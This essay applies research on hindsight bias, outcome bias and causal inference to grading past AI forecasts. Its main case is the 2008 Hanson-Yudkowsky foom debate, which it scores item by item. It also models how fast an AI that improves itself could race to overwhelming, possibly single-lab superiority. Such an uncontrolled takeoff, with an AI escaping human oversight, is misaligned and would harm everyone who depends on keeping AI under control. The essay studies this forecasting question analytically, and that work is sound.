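# Grading past AI-strategy judgments in hindsight: the foom debates, hardware overhang and the founding of safety-focused labs

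## What can be graded in a strategic judgment, and what distorts the grade

A strategic judgment about artificial intelligence (AI) is a view about how the technology will develop, or what to do about it, that major later choices depend on. People who worry about advanced AI have made many since the early 2000s. Some chose their research because they expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks. Others started companies because they thought a safety-minded developer at the front of the field would make the whole field less dangerous. Enough time has passed for critics, and sometimes the people who made these judgments, to grade them. The 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over "foom", a fast, local jump in one AI system's ability caused by the system improving itself, produced forecasts that can be compared with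 later events. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 was a decision, and a verdict on it depends partly on what would have happened without OpenAI.

Past judgments about AI strategy are hard to grade because people often mean different things when they call a judgment "right", and because they all know how events turned out. Statisticians and psychologists have studied both problems since the 1970s, mostly using surgery, old wars and small gambles as examples.

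### Four things to grade

Suppose a baker who rents a shop on a high street hears that a supermarket chain is interested in the empty site opposite. She puts a 70% chance on its opening there by the end of next year, based on a planning notice, some surveyors she saw on the pavement, and what happened to a butcher in the next town. She moves the bakery to a street near the station. Two years later the supermarket is open and the bakery makes £60,000 a year. Was she right?

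She forecast that the supermarket would open on that site by that date, and anyone who walks past can check whether it did. To be checkable, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are terms fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. If she had said only that "the big chains are coming", a petrol station that sold bread might have counted as a success. Even with good criteria, the opening does not show that 70% was the correct probability, because it is also consistent with a forecast of 95%.

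A judge has to grade her reasoning separately, by reading her notes. If the planning notice was for a different site, she was lucky, and the judge couldn't tell that from the high street alone.

Whether she was wise to move depended on her stakes as well as her odds. If moving was cheap and staying risked ruin, she might have been wise to move at 30%, and just as wise if the supermarket had never come. This judges her decision *ex ante*, by the information available beforehand, rather than *ex post*, by what people know afterwards. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a 1984 passage by the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet". He meant that one grades a bet by its odds and stakes.

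The last thing to grade is the decision's effect on the world, which is the £60,000 minus whatever she would have made on the high street. This effect can't be calculated because no accounts show what she would have made there.

So the forecast is the only one of the four we can grade just by looking at what happened. In conversation, people easily confuse them. They say she was right about the supermarket, so the move was clever, so it saved the business. Each "so" needs its own evidence. She might have been right about the supermarket and still have done better by staying, if shoppers on their way to it had filled her old shop.

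### The half of an effect that nobody observes

Statisticians have a notation for the missing accounts. Let Y(1) be the bakery's yearly profit if the baker moves and Y(0) its profit if she stays. These are the potential outcomes, and the effect of moving is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

She moved, so Y(1) is £60,000. Y(0), the outcome had she not moved, is the counterfactual, and we can't observe it. Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which built on Donald Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both values at once for the same unit, whether a patient, a shop or a country, so nobody can observe the effect. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years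 on the standard treatment but only one after a new operation. The operation's effect on her is therefore minus three years, but a doctor who gives her the standard treatment sees only the four years she lives.

Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some other cause, which matters a good deal for strategic judgments. Suppose the baker would have made £45,000 a year by staying and carrying on as before, and £58,000 by staying and putting in coffee tables. The move was then worth £15,000 a year compared with the first option and £2,000 compared with the second. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. A baseline is the counterfactual world against which one measures a decision's effect. Two people could agree on every fact about the bakery and still disagree about what the move was worth because neither had named a baseline.

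Holland describes two ways around the Fundamental Problem. One is to assume that, without the action, things would have stayed as they were. A person who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on assumes it would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago and does not usually come on by itself. The baker could likewise use last year's profit on the high street as an estimate of Y(0). But her whole reason for moving was that a supermarket had opened on the street, so conditions there had not stayed the same.

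The other way is to average, as medicine does. A trial might assign 1,000 patients by coin toss, 500 to the operation and 500 to the standard treatment, and find that the first group lives another 3.5 years on average and the second another 3.0. We still see only one potential outcome for each patient. But because chance alone sorted them, the groups should be much alike in age, frailty and everything else, so each group's average can estimate how the other group would have done on the same treatment. The half-year difference estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E denotes an average over the population. Joyce's own effect is still unknown, but the average effect is mostly good enough for choosing next year's treatments.

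A choice made once does not allow the swap, because there is only one baker and no randomized group to compare her with. An economist might learn something about moving in general by comparing forty bakeries that faced a new supermarket, provided the bakeries were similar and the ones that moved were not simply better run. Even that is hard for the founding of a company in a new industry, because the comparable cases are few and influence one another. An estimate of Y(0) there has to rest on argument, and people who start with different views of the industry will reach different estimates.

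### Hindsight bias

A judge can grade the reasoning, or the decision *ex ante*, without Y(0), but must consider only what the baker knew before the supermarket opened. There is a fair amount of evidence that people do this badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

The classic demonstration is psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage came with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, so three of them were told something false.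 All the students then estimated the probability of each ending based on the passage. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% in the group told no ending and 57.2% in the group told that the British won. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% in the group told no ending and 38.4% in the group told that the Gurkhas won.

Fischhoff ran the design six times with four different events, which yielded 24 comparisons. In all 24, being told that an ending had occurred raised the probability students gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds rose by an average factor of 1.96, and the factor was largest for endings that had seemed least likely beforehand. The reported ending also changed what the students counted as evidence. In a Hebrew-speaking sample, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the remark that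 British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

One could object that a British victory is slight evidence about colonial warfare, so these students may have been right to revise their view of how the war had stood. Fischhoff concedes that there is no agreed way to assign the correct probability to a unique event. If someone puts the chance of a thermonuclear war during the 1960s at 7%, he writes, the only answer we can rule out is 100%. His later experiments largely avoid this problem. He told 80 students an ending and asked them to respond as they would have without it, and he asked another class to guess what uninformed students had said. He could then check both sets of responses against the uninformed students' actual answers. Informed students still gave the reported ending 9.2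 points too much probability in one experiment and 8.7 in the other, hardly less than when nobody had asked them to ignore it.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on the trips. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

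Replications of Fischhoff's original design disagree about how strong the effect is. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated his second experiment with 890 participants. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists theirs as a success in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas also lists two failures. For the first, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. With 431 Brazilian participants, they found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled every comparison. The second, by Pinto in 2024, has nearly the same topic and wording, so the two may well rest on the same data, which would leave roughly one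 clear success and one clear failure.

These replications all concern short, neutral stories about strangers, but the review by Roese and Vohs (2012), also titled *Hindsight Bias*, counts more than 800 papers on the bias, in fields from medical diagnosis to business start-ups. It distinguishes misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen") from believing that the event was inevitable and from believing that one could have foreseen it. It also reports that the bias is stronger when people have a better explanation for the outcome. A surprising outcome seems predictable in retrospect only once people have found an explanation that makes sense of it, and the bias shrinks when they make themselves think of other explanations.

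Blank and colleagues conclude in a 2026 study that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They asked 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their results had seemed, as the psychologist Mark Rubin summarises in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Presenters who had preregistered their predictions answered much like those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). Another reading is possible, since these were self-reports that nobody compared with earlier forecasts. Either way, a dated, written forecast still serves its main purpose of letting other people check it.

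Roese and Vohs argue that whether hindsight is an error depends on what the knowledge is used for. A physician who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should treat it, but should not conclude that a colleague ought to have seen it on last year's X-ray, which looks clean. Because of hindsight bias, once the supermarket is built, the planning notice looks decisive and everyone on the street thinks they knew it was coming. Oddly, the baker's forecast then gets less credit than it should, while the greengrocer who stayed looks more foolish than he was.

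### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts estimates of probability. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result rather than by what the decider could have known, and it persists even when raters are given the probabilities. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment to isolate it, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards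 that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

Because the students might have credited the physician with knowledge the story left out, Baron and Hershey turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nothing more can be known. In one case, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, the students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the outcome of the option he rejected. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. If nobody sees how the alternative to a decision would have turned out, the judge has to imagine that outcome and may grade the decision by it.

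The finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The study used a single scenario. It also had no group that heard no outcome, so it can't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

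Their participants also differed from the Pennsylvania students in that only 44 of them said outcomes should probably or definitely be left out of the rating. These 44 still showed the bias, with a gap of 0.75 points, though the estimate is rough because the group is so small. Most of the others thought that outcomes *should* count, so the effect hardly violated their own standard. Anyone warning them against it would first have to persuade them that it is a mistake.

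### When a result is fair evidence, and how much

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decider knew (Actor Information), what both the decider and the judge know (Joint Information), and what only the judge knows, such as the outcome. If everything relevant is Joint Information, as with the roulette wheel, the outcome is no further evidence about the quality of the choice. But if the decider knew things the judge does not, a bad result is some evidence that the hidden information was also bad, or that the decider used it badly. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect poor decisions before any inquiry has reported. Hershey and Baron's *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) returns to the question of when such judgment is justified. The argument applies strongly to strategic decisions, because the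 founders of an AI company know a great deal about their colleagues, their funders and their own intentions that outsiders have to guess at.

How much a result should move an outside judge depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under a rival view. The baker gave the supermarket a 70% chance of opening, and her landlord gave it 20%. It opened, so the ratio is 70/20, or 3.5 to 1 in favour of the baker's view. People also state the ratio in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm, which here is about 1.8. A judge multiplies their prior odds by the ratio to get their new odds, so someone who had trusted the baker and landlord equally should now favour the baker's view by 3.5 to 1.

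Decisions seldom give ratios that large, because luck has more room to work. Suppose that good decisions turn out well 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. One good outcome then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. A judge who began at even odds moves to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance that the decision was good. If the same person makes further decisions, all good or all bad, and their outcomes are independent, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 again:

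| Good outcomes in a row | Odds that the decisions are good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |

It takes six straight successes to pass 90% confidence that a decider is good. Each failure cancels one success, and a good decider has less than a 5% chance of getting the first six decisions right. On average, a good decider would need about thirty decisions to have six more successes than failures.

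The 60% and 40% are only assumptions. If skill counted for more, say 90% against 10%, one success would bring the judge to 90% confidence. At 55% against 45%, it would take eleven in a row. For large calls about a new technology, the low end seems more plausible, though nobody has measured it. Baron and Hershey add that a judge can learn the odds themselves from outcomes only within a sequence of similar decisions, much as one learns the make-up of an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards. Strategic calls seldom come in a sequence as long as six. When one person does make several in a decade, they tend to depend on the same few facts about how AI developed, so six successes are much weaker evidence than six independent ones.

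## The 2008 foom debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated foom in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to a guide on the forum LessWrong titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The main source is the book of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which runs to some 700 pages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published it. In 2006, under an earlier name, the institute had asked for money to build a self-improving AI, so the question of who was right also bore on that plan.

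### Fast, and local

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "foom" to mean an AI far smarter than anything else around that could soon deliver technology humans would need decades to develop, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. He wrote that most critics objected to "fast". Hanson objected instead to "local", the idea that one AI would pull away from everyone else.

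The argument for speed rests on feedback. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 after thirty years, while one who buys more bonds with it has earned about $1,645. The first owner's total, y, grows in a straight line with time, t. The second owner's grows in proportion to itself:

y = m·t (interest spent)

dy/dt = m·y, so y grows as e^(m·t) (interest reinvested)

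Yudkowsky thought that human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially, although the human brain had hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would improve the researcher as well as the research, so he expected growth faster than exponential. He mentioned the equation dy/dt = e^y, though he didn't mean it literally. If y starts at 0, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

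Yudkowsky did not think feedback always has this effect. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets one boost and then never improves again. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could rewrite some of its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases k more on average. After 10,000 rounds, a k of 0.9994 leaves about one neutron for every 400 at the start, while a k of 1.0006 leaves about 400 for every one. He argued that a self-improving AI should likewise either fizzle or explode, and that only "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" would make it improve steadily.

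Locality needs a separate argument, since a whole industry could go through the same feedback together. Yudkowsky argued that gains would stay where they arose because AIs would find it hard to share them. AIs built on different designs would represent the world differently, so one could not use what another had learned, and an improvement to one AI's code would not fit another's. In 2011 he still pictured a first working prototype running on a single 2 GHz processor and experimenting on its own mental processes.

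Hanson granted that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow very quickly, but he doubted that one team would capture the growth. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computing tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If any group could outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, not because anyone has a theory of cities.

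Hanson also looked at the three largest past jumps in growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Each time the gains spread more evenly than before, and he thought the main cause was better ways of sharing innovations. He called this pattern a useful but weak guide to the next jump. Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's view but warned that his summary might be a straw man. He described a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills. In this picture, the whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers improves together, on an ordinary exponential curve with a shorter doubling time.

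By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If a few big ones remain, the team that finds one can build an AI that finds the next before anyone catches up, but if there are thousands of small ones, no team gets far ahead. The audience at the Jane Street debate favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson noted that the result was probably weak evidence about him, because contrarians usually win such votes.

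### Whose follower would have been more surprised

In 2023, the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate. It assessed predictions from the book on which strong evidence had already come in, and used only that one document to limit cherry-picking. It judged each prediction by whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by later events than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

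Comparing how surprised each man's follower would be is an everyday way to express the likelihood ratio. If a person gave an event probability p and it happened, their surprise in bits is −log₂ p. Suppose Yudkowsky's follower gave 80% to an event that then happened, and Hanson's follower gave it 20%. Their surprises are 0.32 and 2.32 bits. The difference is 2 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the 4-to-1 likelihood ratio.

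But someone has to supply the 80% and the 20%. In a 2008 comment on old predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each item and another person's forecast of the same items. The debate provides rival views on several questions but hardly any probabilities. So the judge, who already knows the outcome, has to imagine how confident a follower of each man would have been fifteen years earlier. Fischhoff's students did badly at much the same task, even when he asked them to ignore the outcome.

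The scorecard separates five predictions that seemed fairly easy to grade from two whose grades depended heavily on how one read the text.

### The five easier items

**Cyc** is a project, begun by Eurisko's creator Douglas Lenat, to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logically linked statements. Hanson admired it in 2008. He found it plausible that, as Lenat held, AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if this theory was anywhere near right. Yudkowsky thought the knowledge was fake. He argued that if every English word in Cyc were replaced with a random symbol, nothing would remain to connect it with the real world. The scorecard gives this item to Yudkowsky, which seems clearly right. Cyc still had customers in 2023, but the leading AI systems did not need its contents. Hanson acknowledged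 in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

Hanson thought it marginally more likely that brain emulations, which are detailed scans of particular human brains running on computers, would arrive before AI that people had programmed. Yudkowsky thought the reverse. AI has advanced a great deal since then, while emulation looks about as distant as it did in 2008. This counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, because both men stressed how uncertain they were about dates.

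Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same source code would struggle to share what they had learned. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then converge. He expected AI to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

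The scorecard rates Hanson the clear winner. Neural networks, especially transformers, have displaced most of the designs that Yudkowsky saw at conferences. Developers routinely reuse the internal representations of one trained network, such as the early language model BERT, in another system. They can adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty. They can even combine two differently tuned copies of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

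In the discussion beneath the scorecard, several readers said they would have scored this item the other way. Averaging weights works only when two networks share a starting point and their early training, which most large language models do not. One reader argued that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky's view predicts and would be very surprising if Hanson's were right. Others answered that a developer can train one model on another's outputs or join two models with connecting layers. They also thought people seldom bothered to merge language models because the models had all been trained on much the same text.

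Both camps seem to be right about something, because the item covers two different claims. A judge will favour Hanson if the question is whether people build on one another's trained systems, and Yudkowsky if it is whether two separately trained systems can pool their knowledge. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could buy standard, ready-processed content off the shelf and plug it into a new AI. Nobody could then, but developers can now download trained networks, which is close to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky also wrote that cheaper computing would make it easier to share the raw data and let each AI learn for itself, which is a fair description of how developers train large language models.

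**Sharing of improvements.** Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to itself to stay local for the same reason that its knowledge would. The scorecard's author thinks he was clearly wrong, because a better transformer would help with speech, language and images. The author adds that groups build on each other's work so readily that many people worried about AI would like the research to be secret.

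The strongest version of the prediction in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book is that improvements would stay within the project that made them if AI projects at the time of takeoff had designs as incompatible as those of 2008. The designs converged, so that condition was not met. Yudkowsky was also writing about AIs that modify their own code, whereas the scorecard's evidence is about human engineers who read each other's papers. "Clearly wrong" is therefore too harsh, though he still loses some credit because he offered the incompatibility of 2008 as a reason to expect a local jump and did not foresee how much that incompatibility would shrink.

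Yudkowsky expected AI to be mostly a matter of algorithms. In 2008 he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate", with no real numbers behind it. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit for recent successes.

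The scorecard's author gives this item to Hanson and considers it a little more important than Cyc, because the growth of computing power was perhaps the central trend in AI over the previous dozen years. Modern deep learning is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet stood out more for its code, which ran on graphics chips, than for a new algorithm. That code let its developers train a much larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for training runs doubled every six months or so, and the increase was nearly always key to better results, which would have seemed very strange to someone who held Yudkowsky's view.

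Here too, readers objected that algorithms had also improved quickly over the same years, and that small models had caught up with larger, older ones. One reader suggested that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Others pointed out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that a useful language model can run on a laptop.

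The forecast still fails, but it differs from the claim about desktops. Yudkowsky said that a suitable algorithm for an old desktop exists, and he is not refuted just because nobody has found one. He later attributed the field's reliance on huge computers to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", which could be true. But a forecast about AI has to allow for the researchers the field actually has, and people who planned for a breakthrough on a small machine would have been looking in the wrong places.

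### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

The first of the two harder items is whether AI would need the accumulated knowledge of human civilisation. Yudkowsky thought that the right architecture could do without much of it. At Jane Street in 2011, he said that humans had overtaken animals, despite the animals' head start of millions of years, because humans had the better architecture. Hanson thought that AI would need that knowledge. He said in the same debate that if someone gave a group of humans better brains but left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had a much larger stock of culture.

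In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no human games and became superhuman within days. Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side, arguing that AlphaGo Zero had discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and played better as a result. He wrote that the situation looked "nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis". Hanson replied that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress without human content.

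Hanson's reply has some force. Suppose a follower of Yudkowsky would have given a 90% chance to a program mastering Go without human games, and a follower of Hanson 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, or 0.6 bits, about as much as a single good outcome in the earlier example of good and bad deciders. The ratio would be much larger only if Hanson's view made such a program very unlikely. That is hard to show because Go suits self-play unusually well. Its rules are simple and complete, and the winner is always clear. But Hanson did not say in advance which tasks counted as narrow, so he could have given the same reply to many other results.

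Later evidence pointed the other way. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and much more varied play, started from records of human games. GPT-4, which was among the most generally capable AI systems in 2023, learned from a sizeable fraction of everything humans have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says the verdict depends on whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero matter more for general intelligence, and treats the answer as uncertain. One of the critical readers would have given the item to Hanson, arguing that game-playing programs had been the exception. That seems the better reading for the systems built so far, though the case for it would weaken if later systems gained most of their ability from practice rather than from human text.

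The last item is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In published dialogues with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled having argued that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". According to him, Hanson had thought that AI would need separate training for many domains and that nothing like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky said the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because GPT-3 was simpler than he had expected and generalised more widely.

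The scorecard's search of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but people do misremember their forecasts as closer to what happened, as those who predicted the results of Nixon's visits did. The book does contain a related claim. Yudkowsky did not think an AI could replace a human biologist without also being able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with human ability in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. This is a prediction that capable AI will have broad abilities, and it does not cover whether its design will be simple.

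The author also considered another version of the item: whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI at the time was about ten insights short of human level, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the sum of a hundred little things, which fits Hanson's view. One reader replied that the transformer is a simple idea, and that the first system to reach a new level usually contains clumsy tricks that later ones can do without. The last item therefore favors Hanson if it is about how researchers make progress, and Yudkowsky if it is about how simple and general the resulting system is.

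Yudkowsky deserves more credit on breadth than the scorecard gives him. Its author set the toaster argument aside in 2023 because AI systems could not yet plan over long periods. Since then, the leading systems have still been single models that do many kinds of work, rather than the population of separate specialists that Yudkowsky said Hanson predicted.

### How the count decides the winner

The scorecard puts Hanson slightly ahead, but notes that other weightings could put the two about level or Hanson far ahead. A commenter replied with a different list and would wait to judge most of the questions, regarding only two groups as already clear. In the commenter's view, short timelines and very general architectures favour Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world favour Hanson. The commenter would also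 give the exchange of learned content to Yudkowsky.

Even with complete agreement about what happened, the score depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| The scorecard's five easier items | 2 | 3 |
| The same five, with the two on sharing counted as one | 2 | 2 |
| The same five, with exchange of learned content reversed | 3 | 2 |
| The reply's list, counting each phrase | 2 | 3 |
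| The reply's list, counting its two groups | 1 | 1 |

There is a good case for the second row. The author says that the item on sharing improvements mirrors the one on exchanging content, and Hanson succeeded on both because designs converged, so counting them separately counts that fact twice. But a plain tally also gives brain emulation as much weight as computing power, which nobody in the discussion would defend.

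The reply's list also has weaknesses, because Yudkowsky did not predict short timelines in the debate. In a 2013 report that the book reprints, he wrote that neither he nor his readers knew which decade AI would arrive in. At most, his view left more room for an early arrival than Hanson's, since Hanson thought progress on Cyc gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. The points about investment and large projects are better supported, as Yudkowsky repeatedly described a small team with a prototype, while Hanson described an industry.

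Both lists also leave out passages that would look bad for one side or the other, including two that would show that both men missed the main route to AI. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson dismisses as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. A language model is not far from that. Hanson could reply that its data are the human heritage he said AI would need, but he was recommending Cyc at the time. The next day Yudkowsky posted a list of misguided ways to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. He added that such methods need not fail, but the two he expected to work eventually were copying the brain and simulating evolution.

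The author also finds some support for Hanson's view that people should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions, such as those of economics, because anyone can fit a new theory to the past. Hanson's forecasts about convergence and sharing came from economics and did well, while Yudkowsky's expectations about computing power came from his reading of human evolution and did badly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the successes are few and overlap. Hanson also departed from his method at least once, since his enthusiasm for Cyc rested on Lenat's own theory of AI, which had no record of successful predictions.

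Yudkowsky has nonetheless maintained that events have supported his views more than Hanson's, and that AlphaGo surprised people who expected gradual progress. Others have looked for his failures. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws attention to the weaker parts of his record, for readers who knew mainly the successes. The debate alone cannot settle either kind of claim, because the two men never agreed on resolution criteria. Yudkowsky later came closer to a proper test when he made a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad.

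### The jump that nobody has tested

All seven items are about side questions. The main claim was that one AI would improve itself from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks. No AI has done so, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky. He expected the jump only once an AI was good enough at AI research to make large improvements to itself, and he described his view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. For each year before that point, a follower of either man would have given a probability of nearly 100% to "no foom this year", so the likelihood ratio is still close to 1 after fifteen years without a foom.

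Yudkowsky listed some things that should not happen if he was right. In one, programmers push a mostly non-self-modifying AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it merely continues to improve smoothly. This comes closer to a real test than anything in the scorecard. He added that an AI of this kind would already count against him to some degree, because it seemed unlikely. Developers have built their leading systems by training them from outside, so by his own standard the evidence already counts slightly against him. The larger test needs an agreed meaning for "roughly human level", which is hard to define for systems that outdo experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

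The main argument against a sudden jump is that AI should get better at AI research gradually, so it will already be doing a good part of the work before it does most of it. The pace of progress just after AI takes over from human researchers should therefore be close to the pace just before. If AI could improve itself much faster than people could improve it, it would have taken over the work sooner.

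This is a strong argument against a jump without warning, but a simple model shows that it does not rule out a very fast finish. Suppose that people alone would double some measure of AI ability every year. Let AI contribute *a* times as much research as people do, and let *a* double whenever ability doubles. The pace is then 1 + *a* doublings a year, and the time left before the model runs away to infinity is log₂(1 + 1/*a*) years:

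| AI's research contribution, relative to people's | Time left |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years |
| Equal | 1 year |
| 10 times | 50 days |
| 100 times | 5 days |

At the handover, in the third row, progress is only twice as fast as with people alone, which roughly matches the argument. Anyone who measures AI's share of the research can also see the trend for several years. Yet the last stretch is as fast as anything Yudkowsky described. Infinity here only means that the model no longer applies, since real research also needs experiments, chips and electricity, which do not speed up just because the researchers do.

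The result assumes that each doubling is no harder to find than the last, which nobody has established. If each doubling instead makes the next one *d* times as hard, then once AI does nearly all the work, the pace changes by a factor of 2/*d* with every doubling. Progress accelerates if *d* is below 2 and slows down if *d* is above 2. It holds steady only if *d* is exactly 2, and Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would almost certainly not keep such a steady pace.

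But the gap is wider in practice. If *d* were anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, ten doublings would raise ability about a thousandfold while the pace sped up or slowed down by less than a factor of three. The world would change enormously without a foom. Developers now use AI systems in their own research, so *d* can in principle be estimated, but this would require knowing both how much of the work AI does and how much harder the remaining work has become.

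Someone who still expects a foom can argue that today's systems are the wrong ones to measure. A different kind of algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain might need only modest hardware and overtake all other systems soon after its discovery. The record since 2012 would then be little evidence about how such an algorithm would behave. This position is coherent and close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2008, but anyone who holds it loses most chances to find out early whether it is wrong.

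Even a very fast final stretch need not be local. The model does not represent who owns the systems, and several companies with similar systems could go through the same acceleration at the same time. Here the scorecard's items on sharing do bear on the main claim, because they show how readily one group's methods spread to others. But that evidence covers people who publish, copy and change jobs over months or years. If the final stretch took fifty days, a leading developer would stay ahead unless its rivals could copy its improvements in that time, and nothing in the record since 2008 shows whether they could.

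## The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

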